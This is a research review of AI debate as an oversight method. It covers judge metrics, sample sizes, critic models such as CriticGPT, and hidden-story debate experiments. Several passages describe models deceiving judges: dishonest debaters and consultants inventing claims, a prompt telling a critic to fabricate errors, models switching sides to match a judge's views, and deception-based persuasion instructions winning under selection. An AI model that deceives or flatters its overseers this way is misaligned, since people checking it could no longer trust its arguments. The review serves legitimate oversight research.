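Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. It works well when each verdict is correct half the time, as in a two-choice debate with randomly placed answers. It can mislead when a judge accepts or rejects solutions and most of the solutions are right. In one open consultancy, the judge agreed with the consultant every time and scored 60.8%, because the consultant was right that often.

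Other measures start from four counts. True positives (TP) are right answers that the judge accepts, and false positives (FP) are wrong answers that it accepts. True negatives (TN) are wrong answers that it rejects, and false negatives (FN) are right answers that it rejects. Then:

Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

F1 for accepting = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 for rejecting = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)

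Macro-F1 = the average of the two F1 scores

Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Macro-F1 gives rejecting wrong answers the same weight as accepting right ones, even if wrong answers are rare. The Matthews coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and a judge who guesses scores about 0. Kenton and colleagues used it to track training because it uses all four counts (right and wrong answers, accepted and rejected) and falls if the judge becomes too trusting or too suspicious.

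Here are three invented judges, each ruling on 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones:

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 80% | 0.44 | 0 |
| Lenient | 76 | 12 | 84% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Strict | 64 | 2 | 82% | 0.77 | 0.59 |

(For the first judge, the formula divides by zero, which is usually counted as 0.) The lenient judge has the best accuracy but catches 8 of the 20 wrong answers, compared with 18 for the strict judge. The strict judge may well be better for training, since each wrong answer a judge accepts rewards the model for a mistake.

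Michael pointed out in his comment that macro-F1 also has a weakness: a judge who guesses can score higher or lower depending on how often they accept answers. If half the answers are right, a judge who accepts at random half the time scores 0.50, and one who accepts at random 90% of the time scores about 0.40. Consultancy makes judges accept more answers, so macro-F1 could favor debate even if debate didn't help judges tell right answers from wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues replied that this effect was about one point on their main programming comparison, where the measured gain was 14. They also recalculated their results with Youden's J, which is the share of right answers accepted plus the share of wrong answers rejected, minus 1. A judge who guesses scores 0 on average by this measure, however often they accept. Debate still came out ahead wherever they had claimed a gain, but the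 size of the gain depended on the measure. The same programming debates that gained 14 points of macro-F1 gained only 7.6 points of accuracy.

### What "gap recovered" can hide

Researchers often summarize a result as the share of a gap that a method closes:

Gap recovered = (method − weak baseline) / (strong reference − weak baseline)

Suppose a judge choosing between two answers is right 50% of the time alone, the same as guessing, and 74% of the time after a debate. The debater alone is right 90% of the time. Debate has recovered (74 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 60% of the gap between the judge and the debater. But on 100 questions, the judge still gets 26 wrong after the debates, while accepting the debater's direct answers would give 10 wrong.

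The percentage also doesn't show how large the gap was. By Khan and colleagues' figures, debate recovered a little over 60% of a gap of more than 40 points. In the 2026 training experiments, Kenton and colleagues reported 45%, but the gap was under five points. The solver reached 74.7% accuracy when trained against a critic, about two points more than the 72.6% it reached without one, and 77.3% when trained with the official answers. The 45% is also based on the accuracy of the trained model, not of a judge.

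A verdict that is right 74% of the time can still be useful. On new questions with no answer key, a user can't tell whether the debater is still right 90% of the time, and the verdict provides evidence from outside the model that gave the answer.

A judge who is less accurate than the debater can still be useful as a check on its answers. Suppose people ask the debater for its answer, hold a debate, and accept the answer only if the judge sides with it. If the judge is right 74% of the time whether or not the debater is, then out of 100 answers people will accept about 67 of the 90 right ones and 3 of the 10 wrong ones. About 96% of the accepted answers are right, up from 90%, but people have to look again at the other 30 or so, most of which were right. These figures are optimistic, because the judge is probably wrong more often than average on questions the debater gets wrong.

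### How many judgments are enough

Small experiments can easily miss a real benefit or find one that isn't there. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the *power*), with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none (the *significance level*). For two separate sets of judgments, the number needed in each condition is roughly

n = 15.7 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the typical accuracy and d is the difference to detect. The 15.7 comes from the two chosen percentages. At 75% accuracy, p(1 − p) is 0.1875, so a difference of 5 points takes 15.7 × 0.1875 / 0.05², or roughly 1,200 judgments per condition. A difference of 10 points takes only about 300. Halving the difference quadruples the work.

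By this formula, the 128 questions per task that Kenton and colleagues used in 2024 are enough to reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more on any one task, which is a good reason to pool tasks, as they did. Researchers can also use the same questions in every condition and compare the verdicts question by question, so that hard questions count equally against each method. Fewer questions still give a less precise estimate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports a gain of 14 points for each of two pairs of models, with a 95% interval of about 11 to 18 points on 976 programming problems and 6 to 23 points on 120 puzzles.

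The formula assumes that the judgments are independent, but often they aren't. Khan and colleagues collected 953 human judgments in their main test, but on only 47 questions. If a few of those questions suited debate, asking more people about them wouldn't correct for it. Kenton and colleagues also note that their own statistics count several attempts at the same mathematics problem as separate trials, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

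Small samples are most misleading when researchers report that two conditions came out the same. After some debates, Carro and colleagues asked judges about a related claim instead of the one debated, to see whether the benefit of debate carried over. Accuracy differed by less than a point, which they took as a sign that the benefit did carry over. But with about 90 people in each group, the interval for that difference ran from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other. Judges were less than 8 points above chance on the claims they heard debated, so the true difference could have been large enough that none of the benefit carried over.

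## Testing whether a model can argue and rebut usefully

Researchers test three skills separately, because a debater can convince a judge of a wrong answer, or notice that there is a mistake without being able to say what it is.

| Skill | Test | Usual measures |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading | People or models give their view before and after an argument, or pick the winner of a debate | Change in opinion, share of debates won |
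| Finding a real flaw | The model checks work in which experts have marked the mistakes or planted some | Share of mistakes caught, share of correct work wrongly attacked, share of objections that are sound |
| Explaining the flaw | Graders compare the model's explanation with an expert's, or a weaker reader checks the work with and without it | Share of explanations that match, change in the reader's accuracy |

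### Persuasion

Models caught up with skilled human persuaders only recently. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) notes that early systems couldn't match the rhetoric of professional debaters. The best known, IBM's Project Debater, argued against champions on stage in 2018 and 2019. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, held 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Independent raters gave it a win rate of 51.2%, and it ranked sixth of the 21 debaters.

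Newer models do better than that. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a person rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The persuaders were either AI models or people, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When 43 of the debaters came back after practicing against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place, they were still 4.1 points behind it.

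However, the debaters never argued against the AI. Each persuader talked to a listener with no opponent present, so the setup was a consultancy rather than a debate.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the experimenters held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

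Persuasive skill alone therefore doesn't make a model a safe debater. A model that learns only to win could pile up claims whether or not they are true. Debate is supposed to prevent this by letting the other side reply, and the rules can help. Competitive debating penalizes a team for leaving an argument unanswered, which rewards teams for making many arguments. Irving and colleagues instead proposed that a debater should only have to expose a flaw in one of its opponent's arguments, however many the opponent makes. They also suggested having debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an honest debater could offer a weak argument without losing because of it. Under these rules, any false claim could lose a debater the debate, but only if the opponent can find it.

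### Finding real flaws

OpenAI ran two of the main early experiments on this skill. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticize short summaries of some aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. For the hardest test, people wrote summaries with a deliberate flaw that was difficult to spot. Other readers found the flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they also saw eight criticisms from the model. The help didn't make them noticeably more careless. The people who wrote the flawed summaries considered 71% of the readers' objections valid with help and 73% without.

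McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model called CriticGPT to criticize computer code. They paid programmers to hide subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, and asked them to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three tries. Programmers then rated criticisms of the altered code, and the team used these ratings to train CriticGPT. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, the person who had planted a bug could easily tell whether a criticism had caught it.

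CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than experienced programmers, who took about 50 minutes per review, but it also reported more bugs that didn't exist. A critic that listed more problems caught more real bugs and reported more false ones. People who edited CriticGPT's criticisms caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

The team also tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that a human had rated flawless. When it objected, reviewers who read the objection lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases and little or not at all in the rest. When a second person rated such answers without seeing an objection, the rating was substantially lower in 6% of cases. CriticGPT found problems that people had missed, although it may also have persuaded some reviewers to lower a rating without good reason.

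More recent tests use expert-level work, and some use mistakes that strong models made. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, collected 200 solutions to 80 olympiad-level mathematics problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Experts marked each of the 1,860 steps as right or wrong. GPT-5 was the best of the 29 models that checked these steps. Its published scores imply that it approved about 94% of the correct steps and caught about 79% of the flawed ones. The weaker models missed mistakes because they approved nearly everything. GPT-4.1, for example, approved about 98% of the correct steps but caught only about 14% of the flawed ones.

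For a debate, it matters more whether the critic can find the first mistake in an argument. That is harder, because this test also counts every step that builds on a mistake as flawed. GPT-5's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on flawed and flawless solutions) was 70.6% when it was asked directly for the first mistake and 76.7% when it had to judge every step. Longer reasoning also improved the checking, but taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick checks by a smaller model barely helped. Experiments that give a critic little time to reason may therefore underestimate its ability.

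On most problems, the three models that wrote the solutions judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly. Finding mistakes therefore seems easier than avoiding them, which is somewhat encouraging for debate. But Gemini 2.5 Pro caught fewer of its own mistakes than of the other two models' mistakes. Many debate experiments use two copies of the same model, and the copies may miss the same mistakes.

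Research papers are longer, and many of their mistakes are in prose. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker on published AI papers. The checker reported 316 mistakes in 60 papers, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them (83%). In a separate test, it found 60% of 90 planted mistakes, including 67% of those in formulas and 56% of those in text. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that the reviewing system OpenAIReview found 47.3% of planted errors in mathematical symbols, hardly more than the 45.8% that models found when simply asked for a review. Its lead was larger, at 10 to 18 percentage points, for errors in claims, reasoning and experiments. These figures may understate how many errors the systems can notice, since they make only five to ten comments per paper.

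Not every real mistake matters. In *To Err Is Human*, human researchers considered only 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes substantive. A critic in a debate could point out a real mistake that has no bearing on the answer, and a judge might still hold it against the other side. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) deal with this in *FLAWS* by planting only errors that undermine a paper's key claims, 713 in all.

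Many of the models in these tests are more than a year old, and newer ones probably find more mistakes. But critics also have to check newer models' answers.

### Why better answers make critics' work harder

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong. A critic catches half of the wrong answers and wrongly attacks 10% of the right ones. It therefore raises 5 sound objections and 9 unsound ones, so only 5 in 14, or about 36%, are sound. In general,

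Share of objections that are sound = wc / (wc + (1 − w)f)

where w is the share of answers that are wrong, c is the share of wrong answers that the critic catches, and f is the share of right answers that it attacks. Here is the same critic with three different models:

| Wrong answers per 100 | Sound objections | Unsound objections | Share sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 6 | 77% |
| 10 | 5 | 9 | 36% |
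| 2 | 1 | 9.8 | 9% |

The share of sound objections falls because better models give the same critic fewer wrong answers to catch and more right ones to attack by mistake. To get back to 77% when 10 answers are wrong, the critic could attack only one or two of the 90 right ones. Its task is harder still in practice, because a better model's mistakes are usually subtler. If the critic caught only a quarter of the 10 wrong answers and still attacked right ones at its original rate, the share would drop to 22%.

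The same arithmetic applies to the tests, because the share of a checker's objections that are sound depends on how many steps are flawed. In *Hard2Verify*, 42% of the steps were flawed, so about 91% of GPT-5's objections would have been sound. If only 10% had been flawed, about 61% of the same checker's objections would have been sound.

Saunders and colleagues found that stronger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault. People found nothing to criticize in fewer than 15% of the weakest model's summaries, but in more than 30% of the strongest model's. However, the models' ability to criticize their own summaries improved faster than the summaries became harder to fault. The researchers didn't consider this a law, and the pattern was less clear on their artificial tasks.

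With 10 wrong answers in 100, a judge who believed every objection would reject 5 wrong answers and 9 right ones, and so would be correct 86% of the time, compared with 90% for a judge who ignored the critic and accepted every answer. The critic therefore makes the verdicts worse unless the judge can tell sound objections from unsound ones. In a debate where the critic has to object every time, the judge learns nothing from the fact that it objects, so the critic's usefulness depends on whether the judge can check what the objection says.

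### Explaining a flaw to a weaker reader

Some flaws are easy to show. Saunders and colleagues tested critics on logic puzzles in which a solver must set each of several variables to true or false so that every condition on a list holds. Finding such a solution can be hard, but a critic can refute a wrong answer by naming one condition that fails, and the reader only has to check that condition.

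Flaws in expert work are often less obvious. In one solution in *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro treated two polynomials as identical after showing only that they were equal at a single point, and a fairly strong open model approved the step. A critique that only calls the step unjustified gives a weaker reader nothing to check. A counterexample would help much more, such as *x* and *x*², which are different polynomials but both equal 1 when *x* is 1.

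Saunders and colleagues compared how well their models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could describe what was wrong with it. The results suggested that the models could detect flaws they didn't describe, and this gap did not clearly narrow in larger models.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in newer models. One of its datasets contains 191 correct and 191 flawed solutions to GPQA Diamond questions. The best model scored an F1 of 0.80 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but it found the error the expert had identified in only 69% of the flawed solutions. Some of these misses reflect disagreement about where an error begins. Even with the correct solution to compare against, OpenAI's o3 agreed with the expert only 79% of the time. Still, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at noticing flawed solutions and clearly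 worse at naming the error, so testing only whether they noticed flaws would not have shown this difference.

People aren't necessarily better than models at finding errors. On medical questions, the best model identified the error in 80% of flawed solutions, compared with 34% for a single clinician. Both models and people had the most trouble with arguments that reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reasons. The best model explained what was wrong with 40% of these arguments, and human experts did so for 26%. Debate experiments usually score only the final verdict, so they count a debater who wins with such an argument as a success.

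An explanation that matches an expert's may still be too hard for a weaker reader to follow. The direct test is to give it to weaker readers and see whether their verdicts improve, as Saunders and colleagues did with their flawed summaries. The test should also include correct work, because a clear explanation of a flaw that doesn't exist can badly mislead the reader.

Experimenters can also ask for objections that are easier to check. A prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tells the model to stop at the first bad step, quote it briefly and explain what is wrong. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) rewrites a proof as separate modules and checks each one, which should also give a reader less to look at. Such instructions work only if the model can follow them well, and GPT-4 used quotations poorly in Michael and colleagues'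 debates.

### Models that argue half-heartedly for falsehoods

Most debate experiments also need a debater who argues well for the wrong answer, but a model trained to be truthful may concede, as Khan and colleagues' debaters often did. The two debaters may also end up arguing for the same position in different words, which leaves the judge with nothing to decide.

In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues tried to prevent this by making each debater stick to a broader view of the topic. For example, one false claim was that US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research. The debater defending it had to stay consistent with the view that supersonic aircraft had never existed, so it couldn't shift its position towards the truth. However, the broader falsehood may be easier to reject than the narrow one, especially if the judge knows about Concorde.

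Another approach is to give the model explicit permission to lie. Kenton and colleagues wrote a prompt that tells a critic to make the judge reach the wrong verdict, by inventing a plausible error if the solution is right and explaining away the real errors if it is wrong. A critic with this permission may lie more boldly, but its lies won't necessarily be convincing.

Some evidence suggests that models argue less persuasively for positions they don't believe. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, asked four models about moral dilemmas and other contested questions. They kept the 145 questions on which each model gave a stable answer and had the models debate both sides, with a weaker model as judge. All four were more persuasive when they argued for their own view. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments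 without being told which side the debater believed, it rated those against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant.

One possible explanation is that the judge already agreed with the debaters. It chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing, and language models may share many opinions. If so, a model would win more often when defending its own view, even if it argued equally well for both sides. The questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show whether debaters had an advantage when arguing for the truth.

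Letting models choose their side doesn't ensure that they argue for what they believe. When Carro and colleagues gave a model a description of a judge who was likely to disagree with it, the model often switched to the judge's side. Without the description, it rarely switched.

A debate test overstates how accurate the judge would be against a determined liar if the dishonest debater doesn't always try to win. Suppose the judge is right 95% of the time when that debater concedes or barely tries, and 65% of the time when it argues well. If it concedes or barely tries in 40% of the debates, the judge will be right in 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 65% = 77% of them. The experimenters would report 77%, but accuracy would fall to 65% if the model always argued well, which training it to win debates would encourage.

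If a model argues badly for wrong answers, an experiment can also miss a benefit of debate. The lone consultant in consultancy then won't fool many judges, so debate has fewer mistakes to prevent. This may partly explain why debate didn't help in Michael and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4.

Experimenters can check whether a model argues poorly for wrong answers by counting how often it concedes and measuring how often a lone consultant persuades the judge to accept a wrong answer. If the consultant rarely succeeds, high accuracy in the debates may show only that the model is bad at defending wrong answers. Experimenters can also have skilled people write the case for the wrong answer, and see whether the judge is as accurate as when the model writes it.

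## Debates about a text the judge cannot read

Once a model can argue and rebut, two copies of it can debate in front of a judge. Researchers have most often tested this with stories from QuALITY, which are usually science fiction of about 5,000 words. The debaters can read the story, but the judge can't.

A judge who hasn't read the story can't tell a real plot from an invented one. If the debaters couldn't quote the story, a dishonest debater could make up events that fit the wrong answer, and the honest debater could only deny them. So experimenters allow quotations from the story and check them against the text.

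### Verified quotation

In Khan and colleagues' version, modeled on one from Ansh Radhakrishnan's 2023 work at Anthropic, debaters put each quotation between markers. A program then searches the story for an exact match, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. The judge sees each quotation marked as verified or unverified and is told to trust only verified ones. Kenton and colleagues ran a similar check but had to ask for "passages", because models asked for a "quote" often looked for something a character had said.

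The quotations give the judge a few facts that neither debater can fake, and the judge can compare everything else the debaters write with them. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only the arguments, their model judge became less accurate.

But the check shows only that the quoted words are in the story, not who spoke them, whether the speaker was lying or what the next sentence says. One question in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) is about the main concern of an alien ship that has trapped some humans. The right answer is that the ship wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is the same except that bounty hunters replace the masters. The writers on both sides quoted the same genuine line, in which the ship worries that its masters will be displeased if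 the humans arrive damaged, and it fits both answers. A writer attacking the wrong answer then found another line: "My masters merely wish to question and examine you." Even a judge who hasn't read the story can see that this makes bounty hunters unlikely.

The same writer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quotation can prove this, but the other side could easily refute it with one if it were false, so its failure to do so is also evidence that the claim is true.

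### Two early failures

In the first of these experiments, the judge could read the story only briefly. Sam Bowman's group at New York University wanted to know whether people could answer hard questions about a text without spending the roughly 20 minutes it takes to read. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 freelance writers read the stories and wrote arguments of up to 500 characters, supported by one to three quotations. A writer earned 10 cents when a reader chose a right answer the writer had argued for, and 50 cents when a reader chose a wrong answer the writer had argued for.

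The readers were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question. Some saw only the story, some also saw both sides' quotations, and some saw the quotations and the arguments. They could click on a quotation to see it in context. On the roughly half of questions with the most tempting wrong answers, they were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations and 71.7% with the quotations and arguments. So the quotations helped a little, but adding the arguments did not help further. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the readers said they mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

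One possible reason was that the two sides never answered each other. In their second experiment, Parrish and colleagues therefore had writers rebut the existing arguments, and gave 16 carefully selected judges up to five minutes per judgment. Judges who saw the story and the quotations were right 74.8% of the time. Those who also saw the arguments were right 72.8% of the time before reading the counterarguments and 72.2% afterward. The differences weren't statistically significant. When the experimenters made guessing less worthwhile, judges abstained more often, but the arguments still didn't help.

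Bowman wrote in *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (2022), a post about the first experiment, that the experiment should barely change anyone's view of debate because the setup was so restricted. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original proposal, replied that he strongly suspected longer debates could handle these questions, and that it would be significant news if they couldn't. Beth Barnes was less hopeful about some of the questions. In her own experiments with long texts, people often couldn't say why they thought a passage implied something, so they couldn't defend their reading in a debate. She also pointed to cases where the evidence is many quotations that each prove very little.

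### Human debaters and GPT-4

Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story. Nineteen people served as debaters and judges. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, of which 250 could be quotations. A lone consultant had twice as much space. After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer and either asked for another round or stopped. Each extra round carried a small penalty for the judge, because a long enough debate would have revealed the whole story.

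| Who argued | Judge accuracy after debate | Judge accuracy after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 84% (154 debates) | 74% (96 consultancies) |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87 debates) | 80% (76 consultancies) |

The advantage of debate between humans was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds instead of 4. Human consultants who had to defend the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the wrong verdicts on human consultancies, the judge couldn't get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key evidence, which an opponent in a debate would have had every reason to supply.

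GPT-4 was much worse at lying than the humans were. When it was a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer, and only 74% if it argued for the right one. Its lies may have been clumsy enough for judges to catch, while its poor arguments for the right answer may have left them in doubt. GPT-4 was also a poor opponent in debates. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as the humans did, and 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for humans.

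The sample was too small to show that debate didn't work with GPT-4, though these figures are often read that way. With 87 debates and 76 consultancies, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 15 points in favor of consultancy to about 10 points in favor of debate, so the benefit could have been as large as it was for humans.

Judges were still overconfident after human debates. When they were at least 95% confident, they were right 88% of the time. The scoring rule penalized confident mistakes heavily, and in the other three conditions the average judge would have scored better by declaring even odds at the start and stopping there.

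### Stronger models and more persuasive ones

Khan and colleagues had models do all of the arguing, mainly GPT-4-Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4. They made it more persuasive with *best-of-N* sampling, in which the model wrote 16 versions of each argument and a second copy, which couldn't see the story, picked the one it rated most likely to convince a judge. The procedure never used the correct answers. Some judges were models and others were people, 21 of whom had passed a training and test phase.

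| Judge | Alone | After consultancy | After debate | With the full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% |

With debate, people scored almost as high as the 89% reported for people who had read the story, but the two scores come from different sets of questions. The 89% is from the original QuALITY study, whose readers answered a wider set of hard questions. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every careful reader had answered correctly, so their judges would probably have scored higher than 89% with the story in front of them.

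To study persuasiveness, the researchers built 20 debaters from four models, with different amounts of sampling and revision, and had them debate each other. They summarized the results as Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which

Chance that debater 1 beats debater 2 = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

where R₁ and R₂ are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Each debater got one rating for arguing for right answers and another for arguing for wrong ones. The ratings for right answers were higher, and the gap between the two was larger for debaters that were more persuasive overall. When each debater then faced a copy of itself on new questions, the judge was more accurate with the more persuasive debaters.

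With consultants, by contrast, more sampling helped the dishonest one more than the honest one, and the judge's accuracy fell. One likely reason is that models trained to be honest start out as poor liars, so choosing the best of 16 attempts improves their lying a great deal. In a debate, the opponent also gets 16 tries at finding a quotation that exposes the lie.

This is the result that supporters of debate would hope for, since it suggests that training models to win would make judges more accurate. There are three reasons for caution:

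- **Ability.** The underlying model predicted persuasiveness better than anything else did. The more persuasive debaters were also generally more capable, so the trend doesn't isolate the effect of persuasion.
- **The selector.** GPT-4-Turbo both picked the arguments and judged the debates. When a different model picked them, accuracy rose less clearly with the debater's skill.
- **A gullible judge.** In a talk called *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that the model judge had believed consultants about 90% of the time. If half of the consultants are wrong, such a judge can be right at most 60% of the time, however the consultants argue. Some of debate's lead over consultancy therefore came from the judge's weakness.

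*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found the same trend for debate with a less gullible judge. The judge was trained to give calibrated probabilities, and it became more accurate as the debaters improved. Khan and colleagues' human judges were also less accurate with debaters built on two weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, than with any of the GPT-4 debaters.

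### Later repetitions

All of these results are about models from 2023 and 2024. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) repeated the hidden-story setup with Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from 2024, in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*. They started with 35 short instructions telling the debater, for example, to use statistics, flatter the other side or invent data. In each of 20 generations, they dropped the half that won least often and had a model write variations on the rest.

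Instructions that won more debates again led to more accurate verdicts. In a run with the smallest model and ten questions, the correlation between rating and accuracy was 0.89. That probably overstates the effect, because the researchers deliberately bred one group of instructions to be bad at persuading, and a cluster of very weak debaters alone can produce a high correlation. In another run, instructions based on rational argument led for most of the run, but instructions based on deception overtook them in the last two generations. Reedi and colleagues warn against selecting for persuasion alone.

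The experiment compared two ways of choosing instructions and didn't test debate against consultancy. In 2026, Carro and colleagues used other kinds of question, as did *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, so the best figures for stories the judge cannot read are still the older ones.

Repeating the experiment with current models might well give better results. In two thirds of the debates where Khan and colleagues' human judges chose wrongly, the honest debater had picked poor quotations, often missing a line that would have settled the question. Newer models are much better at finding things in long texts, but this would also help them find lines that seem to support the wrong answer, so the net effect is hard to predict. Experimenters would also have to check that the judge doesn't already know the stories, which have been freely available online for years. Khan and colleagues'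 model judge scored 48% alone, so it evidently didn't remember them, but a newer one might.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What the judge could read | Length | Could the judge ask questions? | Who argued | Did it help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, first | Whole story, 90 seconds | One argument per side | No | Freelance writers | No |
| 2022, second | Whole story, 5 minutes | Arguments and counterarguments | No | Freelance writers | No |
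| 2023, human debaters | Quotations only | 2.7 rounds on average | Yes | Mostly student debaters | Yes |
| 2023, model debaters | Quotations only | 3.8 rounds on average | Yes | GPT-4 | Unclear |
| 2024 | Quotations only | 3 rounds | In some debates | GPT-4-Turbo | Yes |

Michael and colleagues suggest that their human debates succeeded where the 2022 experiments had failed because the human debates were longer, judges could ask questions, and judges had to rely on the debaters instead of skimming the story. They also think debaters lie less when the opponent may always get another turn.

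The judge's questions probably matter least, since human judges in Khan and colleagues' debates were equally accurate with and without them. Model judges did best after only one or two rounds, so length isn't a convincing explanation either, at least for them.

Debaters' skill matters, but it doesn't easily explain why debate seemed to fail with GPT-4 in 2023 and succeeded with GPT-4-Turbo in 2024. In their first trial with human judges, Khan and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4 as Michael and colleagues, without best-of-N sampling, and debate still beat consultancy. The difference may come from better prompts or from chance, since the earlier experiment had so few GPT-4 debates.

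The remaining factor is the judge's access to the text, which affects both how much the judge can gain and what experimenters compare debate with. A judge with the story open can search it, so the debaters have less to offer. The 2022 experiments were also a harder test of debate because they compared arguments plus quotations with quotations alone, while the later human experiments compared debate with consultancy or with no help at all. If Parrish and colleagues had reported only how the full set of arguments and quotations compared with the story alone, their first experiment would have shown a small benefit.

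Khan and colleagues also tested debates in which the two debaters could quote the story but not comment on it, with a model as judge. The judge was much more accurate than when it also read their arguments, because free text made it easier for the dishonest debater to mislead it. The best-known positive result for debate therefore agrees with the negative results of 2022 that adding arguments to quotations did not help the judge.

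### Finding evidence or weighing it

The main objection to the hidden-story experiments is that the judge may do better because a debater has found the relevant part of the story, not because debate helps people reason about a disputed claim. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage, and infers that some of the gain comes from retrieving evidence.

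Several other findings support the view that debate helps these judges mainly through quotations rather than rebuttal. Kenton and colleagues found that a single round, with no chance to reply, was enough on these stories, and Arnesen and colleagues found judges equally accurate after one turn and after two. When Khan and colleagues surveyed their human judges, 81% of those who replied said they relied mostly on the quotations. The researchers also had GPT-4 judge debates between copies of itself with no information hidden, and it usually did worse than when it answered the question directly.

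However, the amount of evidence can't be the whole explanation. In the 2023 experiment, human debates revealed 3.5% of the story on average and human consultancies revealed 5.8%, yet judges were more accurate after the debates. Who chooses the evidence seems to matter. A dishonest consultant can quote at length and leave out the line that would expose the lie. In a debate, the opposing debater has a reason to look for that line, and if they find nothing, the judge can trust the claim a little more.

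So the experiments seem to show that having an opponent helps, but mostly by getting evidence to the judge. Someone who trusted a single assistant to pick out the relevant passages wouldn't need a second one. Where that trust isn't justified, an adversarial search is worth having even if the judge does all of the reasoning alone.

Michael and colleagues defend the hidden story as a stand-in for superior knowledge. A very capable model will have taken in far more than its supervisor could read, and the supervisor will have to judge its claims from a few extracts. The comparison is apt for a model that has searched thousands of court decisions or medical papers. The judge can't read them all, but can read the paragraph that one side quotes and the paragraph that the other side says the first side left out. It is encouraging that a debate could usually settle a question with under 4% of the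 story, although 5,000 words of fiction is far less text than such a model would search.

The comparison works less well for knowledge that can't be quoted. Khan and colleagues point out that a model may know things from its training that it can't trace to a source, and Michael and colleagues mention the intuition an expert builds up from many examples. Even with these stories, the answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations in 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong in Khan and colleagues' study.

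## Debates in which the judge sees the whole problem

When the judge can read everything the debaters can, the debaters have to help it reason, not just find evidence for it. This is closer to the case debate was designed for, but the results are less encouraging than when the story is hidden from the judge. Carro and colleagues summarize the earlier research as showing that debate doesn't consistently beat having the judge answer directly.

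*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an early experiment in which human judges who couldn't program had to decide which of two outputs a function would produce. Models advised them, arguing for the wrong output half the time. The team dropped the design after two pilots, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus argued too poorly for wrong answers on easy questions.

### Nine tasks and four judges

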